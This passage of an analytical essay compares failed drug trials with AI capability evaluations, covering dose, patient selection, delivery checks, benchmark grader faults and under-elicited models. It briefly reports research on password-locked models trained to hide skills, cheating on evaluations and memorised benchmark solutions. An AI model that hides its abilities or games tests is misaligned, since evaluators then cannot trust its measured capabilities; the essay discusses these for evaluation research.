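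All this assumes that the drug leaves non-responders unharmed. A drug that helps half of the patients and harms the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero, so enrolling more patients would not reveal the benefit.

### Mepolizumab and dacomitinib

Mepolizumab is an antibody that reduces eosinophils, white blood cells that inflame the airways in some people with asthma. In an early trial, 362 patients received 250 mg, 750 mg or placebo once a month for three months. The trial did not select patients by eosinophil count, and it found no improvement in lung function. The later DREAM trial enrolled 621 people who had frequent severe attacks and signs of eosinophilic inflammation. Over a year, patients on placebo averaged 2.4 attacks, and those on 75 mg averaged 1.2. The FDA approved mepolizumab for severe eosinophilic asthma in 2015.

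Too low a dose can't explain the early failure, because 75 mg later worked and is less than a third of the smallest dose in that trial. The choice of patients is a better explanation, though the endpoint had also changed from lung function to attacks. Patients on 750 mg in the early trial had fewer attacks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the problem may therefore have been that the researchers measured the wrong outcome.

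Dacomitinib blocks EGFR, a receptor that drives the growth of some lung cancers, especially those with certain mutations in EGFR. Two Phase III trials enrolled patients whether or not their tumours had such a mutation. In one, median survival was 6.8 months on dacomitinib and 6.3 months on placebo. In the other, the median time without progression was 2.6 months on both dacomitinib and erlotinib, an older EGFR drug. ARCHER 1050 then enrolled 452 newly diagnosed patients with EGFR mutations and used the same 45 mg starting dose. Patients on dacomitinib went a median of 14.7 months without progression, compared with 9.2 months for those on gefitinib, another EGFR drug. The FDA approved dacomitinib for this group in 2018.

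In Western countries, roughly 10 to 15% of people with this type of lung cancer have an EGFR mutation. If only they benefited, an unselected trial would need between 44 and 100 times as many patients as a trial that enrolled only people with the mutation. The patients' treatment history also differed between trials. Those in the failed trials had already been through other treatments, and those in the placebo trial had already taken an EGFR drug, so some of their tumours had probably become resistant.

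### Asundexian in two diseases

In both of those cases, the patients who benefited were part of a broader group in which the drug had failed to show a benefit. Asundexian is different because its two large trials tested it in different diseases and in different roles.

The drug blocks factor XIa, an enzyme that helps a clot to grow. *FXI and FXII in experimental stroke and FXI in clinical stroke trials* (Mencl, Langhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in baboons in which antibodies against factor XI did not stop clots from starting on an artificial graft but kept them from filling the blood vessel. Developers hoped such drugs could prevent dangerous clots with less bleeding than existing blood thinners cause.

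Bayer compared asundexian, at 20 mg and 50 mg a day, with apixaban in a Phase II trial of 755 people with atrial fibrillation. According to *Factor XI and XIa Inhibitors*, a review of these drugs, the 50 mg dose blocked 92% of factor XIa activity when its effect was weakest and 94% when it was strongest. Bleeding was about a third as common on asundexian as on apixaban, although the estimate was very imprecise. The trial lasted only 12 weeks. At the stroke rate apixaban patients later had in Phase III, 755 people would have had only one or two strokes in that time, so Bayer had to choose the dose from enzyme measurements and bleeding.

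In the Phase III trial OCEANIC-AF, 98 patients on asundexian had a stroke or an embolism (a clot that blocks an artery elsewhere), compared with 26 on apixaban. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates in the two groups, was 3.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.46 to 5.83. Caso and colleagues note that the difference appeared soon after treatment began.

Asundexian had also looked unpromising for stroke patients, because its Phase II trial in them had missed its endpoint, which mostly counted lesions visible only on scans. Bayer went ahead with Phase III anyway. OCEANIC-STROKE enrolled 12,327 people within 72 hours of a stroke that had not come from a clot in the heart, or of a high-risk transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage whose symptoms pass). Participants took 50 mg of asundexian or a placebo along with their usual antiplatelet drugs. According to the American College of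 Cardiology's *OCEANIC-STROKE* (2026), 6.2% of those on asundexian had an ischaemic stroke over a median of 567 days, compared with 8.4% on placebo (hazard ratio 0.74). Major bleeding affected 1.9% of those on asundexian and 1.7% on placebo.

The FDA approved asundexian only for use with antiplatelet drugs in patients who recently had a mild to moderate stroke or a high-risk transient ischemic attack (McCrear, 2026, *FDA Approves Asundexian, First FXIa Inhibitor to Prevent Repeat Stroke*).

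#### Comparator

The different comparators could explain much of the contrast, since asundexian only had to add benefit to existing treatment in OCEANIC-STROKE but had to replace one of the most effective stroke-prevention drugs available in OCEANIC-AF.

In older trials, blood thinners prevented roughly two thirds of strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. If apixaban does the same, about 33 of every 100 strokes that would have happened without treatment still occur. Suppose asundexian is as effective in atrial fibrillation as it was in OCEANIC-STROKE and prevents 26%, so that 74 still occur. Its hazard ratio against apixaban would be 74/33, or about 2.2, so it would do much worse than apixaban in a trial despite having a real benefit.

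The actual result was worse than that. The interval's lower limit of 2.46 corresponds to 82 strokes per 100, so on these assumptions asundexian could have prevented at most about 18% of strokes, and it may have prevented none. The calculation is rough because the two-thirds figure comes from other trials in other patients, but it suggests that the comparator accounts for most of the contrast and that asundexian was also less effective in atrial fibrillation.

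#### Dose

The success of 50 mg in OCEANIC-STROKE shows that the dose was active, but not that it was high enough for atrial fibrillation. Caso and colleagues consider it possible that blocking more than 90% of the enzyme was still insufficient. If enzyme inhibition follows the Emax curve, doubling the dose would raise the day's lowest level of inhibition from 92% to about 96%, which would halve the remaining enzyme activity. Reaching 99% would take more than eight times the dose.

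Abelacimab, an antibody that suppresses factor XI almost completely, provides some evidence against this explanation. *Factor XI and XIa Inhibitors* reports suppression of at least 97% in a trial of 1,287 people with atrial fibrillation, yet there were more strokes and embolisms at both doses than on the standard drug, rivaroxaban. The differences could easily be due to chance, but if incomplete inhibition had been asundexian's only problem, abelacimab should have done better.

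#### Disease

Strokes in atrial fibrillation usually come from clots that form in the heart, where blood pools. Factor XI may matter less to those clots, or the body may have other ways of making them that bypass it. In a small substudy of OCEANIC-AF, apixaban reduced thrombin production more than asundexian did. Thrombin is the enzyme that forms the clot. The patients' arteries differed too, since only a third of the patients in OCEANIC-AF had documented atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries.

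One result from OCEANIC-STROKE complicates this. Asundexian's largest apparent benefit was in strokes of undetermined cause (hazard ratio 0.61), some of which probably came from clots that had travelled from elsewhere. The confidence intervals for the different kinds of stroke overlap, so the ranking may be noise, but the result doesn't suggest that the drug works only on diseased arteries.

The dose a drug needs may also depend on the disease. Mencl and colleagues report that mice were protected from stroke damage even when they kept a quarter to a half of their factor XI activity. If clots in the heart require much stronger inhibition than that, the drug has a different dose-response curve in each disease, and 50 mg could be ample for stroke but too little for atrial fibrillation. Only a trial of a higher dose in atrial fibrillation could establish that.

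### Milvexian at a higher dose

LIBREXIA-AF comes close to being that trial. In people with atrial fibrillation, it compares apixaban with another factor XIa inhibitor, milvexian, at 100 mg twice a day. It has no results yet. Bristol Myers now expects them in the first quarter of 2027 because strokes and other events have accumulated more slowly than planned, according to Fierce Pharma's *Bristol Myers delays Cobenfy Alzheimer’s psychosis readout again amid another quarterly beat* (2026).

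The company's chief medical officer described the slow pace of events as potentially favourable, with some justification. In OCEANIC-AF, the average event rate across the two groups was about twice the rate on apixaban alone, so events would have accumulated faster if milvexian were failing as badly as asundexian did. But a trial also records few events if it enrols people at low risk. The delay is therefore only weak evidence that milvexian is not failing in the same way, and it is no evidence that milvexian is as good as apixaban.

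The dose is four times the 25 mg twice a day that the developers chose for their trials in patients who had had a stroke or heart attack, according to Fierce Biotech's *BMS and J&J's blood thinner flunks phase 3, denting big blockbuster hopes*. The heart-attack trial has already failed. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported in August that milvexian did not reduce cardiovascular events after an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Here again, it is hard to tell whether the dose or the disease explains the failure.

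The case for 100 mg is indirect. Stanford's *LIBREXIA AF Protocol Summary* (2025) explains the choice by citing results from a Phase II trial in knee-replacement patients, but warns against using those results to draw conclusions about atrial fibrillation.

*Factor XI Inhibition for Ischemic Stroke Secondary Prevention* reports no clear dose-response for milvexian in a Phase II stroke trial of 2,366 patients. About 4% of patients on 25, 50 or 100 mg twice a day had a stroke with symptoms, compared with 5% on placebo and 8% on 200 mg twice a day. The researchers added the 200 mg group partway through the trial, according to BioPharma Dive, so those patients may have differed from the others.

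According to another review, *Beyond traditional anticoagulants*, factor XIa inhibitors could again be an option in atrial fibrillation if milvexian is no worse than apixaban, while milvexian's failure would further support the view that blocking this enzyme is not enough for typical high-risk patients.

A milvexian failure would be more informative about asundexian than a success. If milvexian failed at a much stronger dose, it would be hard to keep blaming asundexian's failure on the 50 mg dose. If milvexian succeeded, it would still be unclear whether asundexian would have worked at a higher dose or milvexian is simply the better drug. The two are different molecules, and Caso and colleagues point out that they affect clotting differently in laboratory tests.

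### Models behind the frontier

Evaluators face the same ambiguity whenever a new model passes a test that an old one failed. This ambiguity matters because much of the published evidence on what AI can't do concerns models that were already behind the best available.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026, and a language model working mostly from titles and abstracts identified 18,574 that qualified. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

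The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The audit doesn't establish whether this is because teams that report dates are more careful and also use better models, or because the estimated dates make the other papers look further behind than they were.

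Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They describe a hypothetical study that tests GPT-4o mini on medical cases, with no tools, web search or reasoning mode, and concludes that language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who read only the abstract could not tell how narrow the test was. Generalizing this way is the same mistake as concluding from asundexian alone that no factor XI drug can prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation.

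Of 524 full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 111 (21%) stated whether it was on. In the other 79%, a reader can't tell whether a failure reflects the model or its reasoning setting.

None of this shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, and they state that a result can be correct even if the model tested was far from the frontier. A stronger model might have failed the same medical cases, and it would presumably only have improved the papers' favourable results. The audit therefore measures how far readers have to extrapolate from the model tested to the best one available, and the 52.5% is not an error rate.

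A benchmark's average score can understate how much better a stronger model is at a narrow skill, just as a trial's average result can understate a drug's effect in the patients who respond to it. If only a fifth of a benchmark's tasks depend on a skill, a model that does 50 points better on those tasks and no better on the rest gains 10 points overall. On 100 tasks, the difference between two middling scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so the improvement could be mistaken for noise. An evaluator can fix this by reporting results for each kind of task, which is easier than finding out which patients respond to a drug.

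### METR's developer trials

Dilution also affects studies of people who use AI. The participants and tasks in these studies do resemble the patients in a drug trial, because the same tool may help some of them far more than others.

METR's first such trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The result drew attention because it contradicted the general impression that these tools save time.

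METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is significantly different from zero. The change among the returning developers is more persuasive. If their result is independent of the first trial's, the difference between the two results is a little over twice its standard error, so chance alone would not often produce it.

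The mix of participants had also changed. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

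A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI halves the time needed for 40 of every 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The average saving is 20%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up, 20 of the remaining 80 benefit and the measured saving falls to 12.5%. If they withhold all of them, the measured saving falls to zero. Here developers were removing the tasks that responded to AI from the sample, whereas an ordinary diluted trial still includes the responders among a larger number of non-responders.

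The remaining tasks had problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Other developers ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that the selection makes its new estimates too low. It also calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. That seems right, because although expectations of AI were highest for the missing developers and tasks, METR's earlier work had found developers' own estimates of their speed-up unreliable.

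Both trials' results could be correct for their own time, because the tools had improved and developers had had more practice with them by the second trial. The speed-up with the tools of late 2025 therefore doesn't show whether the slowdown in the first trial came from poor use of the tools. To test that, METR would have had to give the early-2025 tools to developers with more training or a better set-up.

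### A better-tested model or a newer one

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model was under-elicited has to keep the model fixed. Let $S(m, c)$ be the score of model $m$ in configuration $c$, meaning its scaffold, budget and other settings. The difference between an old failure and a new success can be split as

$$S(\text{new}, \text{good}) - S(\text{old}, \text{poor}) = \underbrace{S(\text{old}, \text{good}) - S(\text{old}, \text{poor})}_{\text{under-elicitation of the old model}} + \underbrace{S(\text{new}, \text{good}) - S(\text{old}, \text{good})}_{\text{difference between models}}$$

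People usually know the two scores on the left, but both terms on the right depend on a run of the old model in the good configuration, which is often missing.

The CORE-Bench results from the previous section include that run. Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the leaderboard's standard scaffold and 42% with Claude Code, and Opus 4.5 later scored 78% with Claude Code. The first term is therefore −9 points and the second is +36. The −9 could be noise, but there is no sign that Opus 4.1 would have done better with the newer scaffold. Without the 42% result, someone might conclude from the other two scores that the standard scaffold had been hiding 27 points of Opus 4.1's ability.

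The newer model, however, was under-elicited, since the same scaffold change raised its score from 42% to 78%. A finding of under-elicitation therefore applies to the model the evaluators reran and may not hold for older ones.

Gringras and Salahshoor have this difficulty in their illustration of how several shortcomings in a test might compound. They multiply the fractions of performance that a model might keep after losing its reasoning mode, its tools, a good scaffold and so on, to get about 12% of what a frontier system can do. As they acknowledge, four of the fractions come from comparisons in which the model changed as well as the setting. The scaffold fraction, 0.53, also reflects a switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the loss they attribute to poor testing therefore comes from ordinary progress between models.

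If a team tested GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already available, and GPT-4o passes, the team's claim about what AI could do at the time was wrong, but its result for GPT-4o mini may still be right. Similarly, asundexian's success after strokes in OCEANIC-STROKE refutes anyone who had dismissed the drug, but the FDA has not approved it for atrial fibrillation, and nothing in the trial suggests that patients with that condition should switch to it from apixaban.

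## Checking that the treatment or the test was delivered

Rerunning a failed Phase III trial under better conditions is expensive. It is much cheaper to check whether the drug reached its target in the original trial. The equivalent check in AI testing is whether the model had the tokens and working tools it was supposed to have.

In the opening section's example, a drug with a 30% chance of working before a negative Phase III trial had a 4% chance afterwards, assuming the trial delivered it properly. If there is only a 50% chance that the drug reached its target, the figure after the trial is about 19%. If blood tests or scans then show that it reached its target, the figure falls to 4%. If they show that it didn't, the figure returns to 30%, because a trial of an undelivered drug provides no evidence about whether it works.

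### Exposure, binding and effect

In 2012, scientists at Pfizer published three checks for deciding whether a Phase II trial had really tested a drug. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (Zhu, 2021) explains them. Enough of the drug has to reach the site where it acts and stay there long enough, the drug has to bind to its target, and the binding has to change what the target does.

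| Check | How researchers can measure it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Drug levels in the blood, or in spinal fluid for drugs that act on the brain | Levels at the site of action may be different |
| Binding | Scans that use a radioactive tracer to show how much of the target the drug occupies | Occupying the target may change too little |
| Effect | A biomarker, meaning a measurable sign in the body, that should change if the drug is acting on its target | The target may not matter to the disease |

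If a drug passes all three checks and patients still don't improve, the result counts against the drug and usually against the idea behind it. Bunnage (2011), in *Getting pharmaceutical R&D back on target*, describes Phase II as the test of whether acting on a target helps patients, provided they can tolerate doses high enough to change such a biomarker.

The cancer drug RO6870810 engaged its target, but *Beyond the P Value* reports that tumours responded in only 5.6% of patients who took it with the immune therapy atezolizumab. Underdosing is a poor explanation for the low response rate, and the severe immune side effects would have prevented a higher dose anyway. *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder* attributes the failure of another drug, BNC210, in a Phase II trial to insufficient exposure. Its developer, Bionomics, later replaced the liquid form with a tablet, and a second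 Phase II trial narrowly succeeded (p = 0.048).

When a check shows that a drug didn't adequately inhibit its target, the drug itself may still be at fault. Selumetinib and MK-2206 block two different growth signals in tumours, and their combination failed in a Phase II trial in colorectal cancer. *Approaches to modernize the combination drug development paradigm* notes that the drugs did not consistently inhibit their targets and that their toxicities may have overlapped. If toxicity kept the doses too low, the trial didn't test the idea of blocking both signals, but the combination would still be a failure because patients could not tolerate enough of it.

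The checks also depend on indirect measurements. In a Phase I trial of AZD0424, which blocks the enzyme Src, researchers used reduced bone turnover as a sign that the drug was acting on its target. *A first-in-human phase I study to determine the maximum tolerated dose* reports a clear reduction at 20 mg a day or more, so almost all 41 patients received an active dose. This is good evidence that the drug acted in bone, but weaker evidence that it acted in the patients' tumours. According to *Challenges in translational drug research in neuropathic and inflammatory pain*, a drug's level in the blood may also be a poor guide to its level in the relevant tissue, and researchers don't routinely use the scans that could measure binding there.

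Even Phase III trials have gone ahead without this evidence. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* found that developers had not established target engagement for most Alzheimer's drugs aimed at the protein amyloid. It describes the worst possible outcome as a trial that shows no benefit to patients and did not measure engagement, which leaves the mechanism untested.

### The records of Pfizer and AstraZeneca

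*Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) reports that Pfizer's scientists based the checks on a review of 44 programmes that reached a Phase II decision between 2005 and 2009. Ten of the 44 went on to Phase III. Zhu gives the figures for the programmes with the most and the least evidence, and subtracting these from the totals gives the middle row.

| Evidence on the three checks | Programmes | Advanced to Phase III |
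|---|---|---|
| All three met | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| In between | 18 | 2 (11%) |
| None or only partial | 12 | 0 |

If the evidence made no difference, a split as uneven as 8 of 14 versus 0 of 12 would occur only about once in 500 times. But the checks may not have caused the difference. Researchers can measure binding and effect more easily when they understand a target well, and drugs against well-understood targets probably succeed more often anyway. Pfizer also decided which drugs advanced, and it may have been more willing to continue with those that had complete evidence.

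The review is best known for finding that in 43% of cases nobody could tell whether the trial had adequately tested the mechanism. It isn't clear what the 43% is a share of. The most natural reading is all 44 programmes, which would make 19 cases, but the number could be 13 or lower if the researchers counted only certain failures. Kelly and West's figure of 32% for programmes that Pfizer judged positive leaves 30 that it did not, and 13 of those 30 would also be 43%. The 43% can't be a share of the 34 programmes that did not advance, since no whole number out of 34 rounds to 43%.

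Kelly and West overstate the problem when they write that "nearly all" of the terminated programmes failed to test their mechanism adequately. Even if all 19 uncertain cases were among the 34 programmes that did not advance, they would make up only 56% of that group. Six of the 34 had met all three checks. Some of the uncertain drugs would presumably have failed however well Pfizer had delivered them, so the 43% is not a false-negative rate.

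AstraZeneca reviewed its own projects from 2005 to 2010 and drew up a similar framework. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) lists its five conditions as the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The right tissue condition is closest to Pfizer's checks, since it concerns whether the drug reaches where it has to act.

AstraZeneca's failures seem to have had more to do with choosing targets than with delivering drugs. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that in 40% of the projects that ended for lack of efficacy, the teams lacked either clear data linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. The company had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, which encouraged them to promote weak candidates. When a team began with a biomarker for efficacy in mind, only 18% of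 Phase IIb trials (the later, dose-finding part of Phase II) failed. That low rate may partly reflect a better understanding of the disease.

After AstraZeneca adopted the framework, the share of its candidate drugs that made it through Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. *Six decades of evidence* observes that the company changed its choice of targets, biomarkers, patients and safety tests together, so the figures can't show how much any one of them contributed. The company also cut the number of early projects, and dropping the weakest would have raised the success rate even if it had learned nothing about delivery. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug.

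### FEM-PrEP and VOICE

Exposure can fail because people don't take the drug. In the FEM-PrEP trial, researchers assigned 2,120 women in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania to a placebo or a daily pill of tenofovir and emtricitabine, two drugs that can prevent HIV infection. They stopped the trial early, after 33 infections in the group assigned the drugs and 35 in the placebo group.

About 95% of the women said they usually or always took their pills, and counts of returned pills suggested they had taken them on 88% of days. But blood tests showed that fewer than 40% of the uninfected women tested in the drug group had taken a pill recently, as had about a quarter of those who became infected.

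The VOICE trial had the same problem. It enrolled 5,029 women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe and tested two kinds of pill and a vaginal gel, none of which significantly reduced infections. Participants reported using the products about 90% of the time, but only 25% to 30% of blood samples from the groups assigned active products contained tenofovir.

A different trial, Partners PrEP, enrolled couples in which one partner had HIV. The combination pill cut infections in the other partner by 75%. About 82% of the blood samples from a group of participants who stayed uninfected contained the drug.

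Suppose the pill was equally effective in FEM-PrEP, preventing 75% of infections among women who took it, but only a third of the women did. Infections would have fallen by a quarter, from 35 to about 26, and the trial would have had only about a 20% chance of a significant result. If all of the women had taken it, there would have been about 9 infections and about a 96% chance of a significant result. The 75% may be too high for this trial, because oral tenofovir reaches much lower concentrations in vaginal tissue than in rectal tissue, so women can miss fewer doses without losing protection.

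The VOICE researchers could not tell whether the drug worked by comparing the women who took it with those who didn't. Women with tenofovir in their blood tended to be at lower risk of HIV in the first place, so they would probably have had fewer infections even on placebo. The convincing evidence for the pill came from a randomised trial in which most people took it.

FEM-PrEP and VOICE are therefore very weak evidence against the drugs themselves. But they are good evidence that offering them to women in those settings, with the support the trials provided, did not prevent infections, which a health ministry planning such a programme would need to know.

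### Eptifibatide in IMPACT-II

A check can also be wrong. Eptifibatide keeps platelets from clumping by blocking one of their receptors. Its developers used a laboratory test of platelet clumping, run on blood samples from people on the drug, to choose the doses for the IMPACT-II trial. Laboratories added citrate to keep the samples from clotting, and citrate binds calcium. Eptifibatide blocks its receptor more strongly when calcium is scarce, so the drug looked more effective in the test tube than it was in patients.

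IMPACT-II enrolled 4,010 patients having a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. Within 30 days, 11.4% of those on placebo had died, had a heart attack or needed an urgent further procedure, compared with 9.2% on the lower of two infusion rates and 9.9% on the higher one. Neither difference from placebo was statistically significant. The 0.7-point gap between the two rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the comparison could not have detected a modest improvement at the higher rate. The lack of a better result at that rate is therefore only weak evidence that the dose-response curve had already flattened.

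In the later ESPRIT trial, doctors gave two initial injections of 180 micrograms per kilogram, rather than one of 135, and infused the drug about three to four times as fast. Among 2,064 patients having stents fitted, 6.6% of those on eptifibatide died or had a serious complication within 48 hours, compared with 10.5% on placebo (p = 0.0015). But major bleeding was more common with the drug, at 1.3% compared with 0.4%.

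The trials differed in more than dose. Every patient in ESPRIT was due to receive a stent, and the trial's endpoint covered a shorter period and included a need for rescue treatment. Still, the dose is a better explanation here than for many other revived drugs, because researchers had published the evidence about citrate in 1997, before ESPRIT began. They had identified a specific error in the measurement and could predict from it that a higher dose would work better.

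### ASTIN

ASTIN was a negative trial, and the choice of dose is unlikely to explain the result. It tested UK-279,276, a Pfizer drug meant to limit brain damage after a stroke by keeping white blood cells called neutrophils out of the injured tissue. Within six hours of the first symptoms, the researchers gave 966 patients either a placebo or one of 15 doses between 10 and 120 mg.

A computer updated the estimated dose-response curve as results came in and used it to choose the most informative dose for the next patient. If one part of the range had looked promising, more patients would have received doses there. The curve stayed flat, and the researchers stopped the trial early because it had little chance of finding a benefit.

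If the drug's effect had followed the Emax curve with an $ED_{50}$ of 120 mg or less, the highest dose would have produced at least half the maximum effect. The trial would probably also have detected a benefit that peaked at a middle dose and then declined, which a trial of two or three doses could have missed.

ASTIN could not rule out a benefit that was too small to detect or that depended on treatment within the first hour or two. Its flat curve could also mean that no dose delivered enough of the drug to the right place. The result is therefore strong evidence against this drug at these doses, but weaker evidence against the theory that neutrophils make strokes worse. Similarly, a curve of AI scores that stays flat as the token budget grows can rule out a poor choice of budget, subject to the reservations in the section on dose.

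### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators of AI models can check delivery much more closely than doctors can, because a transcript contains the model's commands, the tools' outputs and where the attempt ended. Evaluators can see from it whether the attempt ran out of tokens, a tool returned only errors or the grader rejected a correct answer.

The research group Epoch AI checked for one of these problems in its runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models reached its high token limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so the limits are unlikely to explain most of the failures. The loops are harder to interpret, because more tokens would probably not have helped, but a scaffold that detected the repetition might have.

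Evaluators can rarely read every transcript, so they have to choose which ones to read. METR read the runs in which a commercial scaffold had done much worse than METR's own. This was efficient because the same model had already done better on those tasks, so a lack of ability was an unlikely explanation. METR also had a language model scan all the runs for cheating and reviewed the ones it flagged. An evaluator who skips this step and corrects only unfair failures will leave undeserved successes in the results.

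A random sample is better for estimating how common a fault is. If faults had spoiled 10% of the failed attempts, an evaluator who read 30 of them at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Thirty clean transcripts are therefore reasonable evidence that fewer than 10% of the failures were due to a fault the evaluator would recognise.

A clean transcript shows that the test ran, but not that the evaluators used the best method. Opus 4.5 scored 36 points higher on CORE-Bench in Claude Code than in the standard scaffold, yet someone reading the standard-scaffold transcripts could easily have seen working tools and a model making poor decisions. Similarly, a blood test in a drug trial can confirm that patients took the prescribed dose without showing whether doctors should have prescribed more.

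### Auditing graders and unsolvable tasks

A grader can fail an attempt that went well. Grader faults caused most of the failures that remained when Opus 4.5 ran CORE-Bench in Claude Code. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from real problems in open-source Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests.

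OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. In 2024, OpenAI had hired software engineers to remove faulty tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark, and three of them reviewed each task.

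| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required details that a correct solution need not have | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for features that the description did not mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

In one task, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. A model could fix the problem and still fail because it had given the function a different name. In another task, the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

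The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of the audited tasks but only 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, where one would expect unfair tests, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks. Choosing tasks this way also makes the opposite fault easy to miss, because models will consistently pass a test that accepts wrong solutions, and the task will never enter the sample.

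The faults greatly affect how the best score should be interpreted. A model that scores 80.9% passes about 404 tasks. If those were all among the 418 tasks without a known fault, its corrected score would be 97%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently using information from its training. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. If 31 of the 404 passes were on faulty tasks, the corrected score would be 89%.

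Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of the original solutions or task descriptions, so some passes on sound tasks may also be due to memory. Scores can therefore understate ability because of unfair tests or overstate it because of memorised solutions, and we can't tell from the audit which effect is larger for a given model. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but it published examples that others can check, and the evidence of memorisation counts against its own models too.

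OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and then withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken.

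Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so these models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the agents' lower count of 200, they must have passed at least 56. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers found to be the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by adding the broken tasks to the passes, and has to either exclude those tasks from the calculation or fix the tests and grade the answers again.

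To check a grader, evaluators need several correct solutions written in different ways, or people who can judge whether a rejected solution actually works. Testing the grader with only the official solutions would not have exposed the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, because the tests and those solutions came from the same code changes.

### Trying the method on a known ability

Drug developers sometimes add a third group to a trial that takes an established drug. If the established drug also fails to beat placebo, the trial was probably unable to detect a working treatment, and its negative result is weak evidence that the new drug doesn't work. An evaluator can similarly test a model known to have the ability, using the same prompt, tools and budget. If that model fails too, the problem is in the set-up.

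It is hard to know whether a model has an ability before testing for it. METR could partly solve this by looking for tasks that the same model had handled much better with another scaffold. Another solution is to hide a known ability on purpose. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden skills without it. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover them fully.

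This is useful evidence that fine-tuning can bring out an ability that ordinary prompting misses. But skills that researchers have deliberately locked away may be easier to recover than skills a model fails to use for other reasons, such as a poor strategy for long tasks. The control also needs to be about as demanding as the ability being tested. A scaffold that lets a model fix a short program may be inadequate for a network attack that takes hundreds of steps, and a successful control on the short program would not reveal this.

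## Retests that failed again and benefits found after the fact

The most direct way to find out whether a drug failed because of its dose or its patients is to correct the supposed mistake and run another trial. Companies did this for two Alzheimer's antibodies, solanezumab and gantenerumab, and both failed again. The drugs bind amyloid-beta, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease, first as small soluble pieces and later as solid plaques. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024), developers chose this target because mutations that cause inherited forms of Alzheimer's increase amyloid production, which suggests that amyloid starts the disease.

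### Solanezumab

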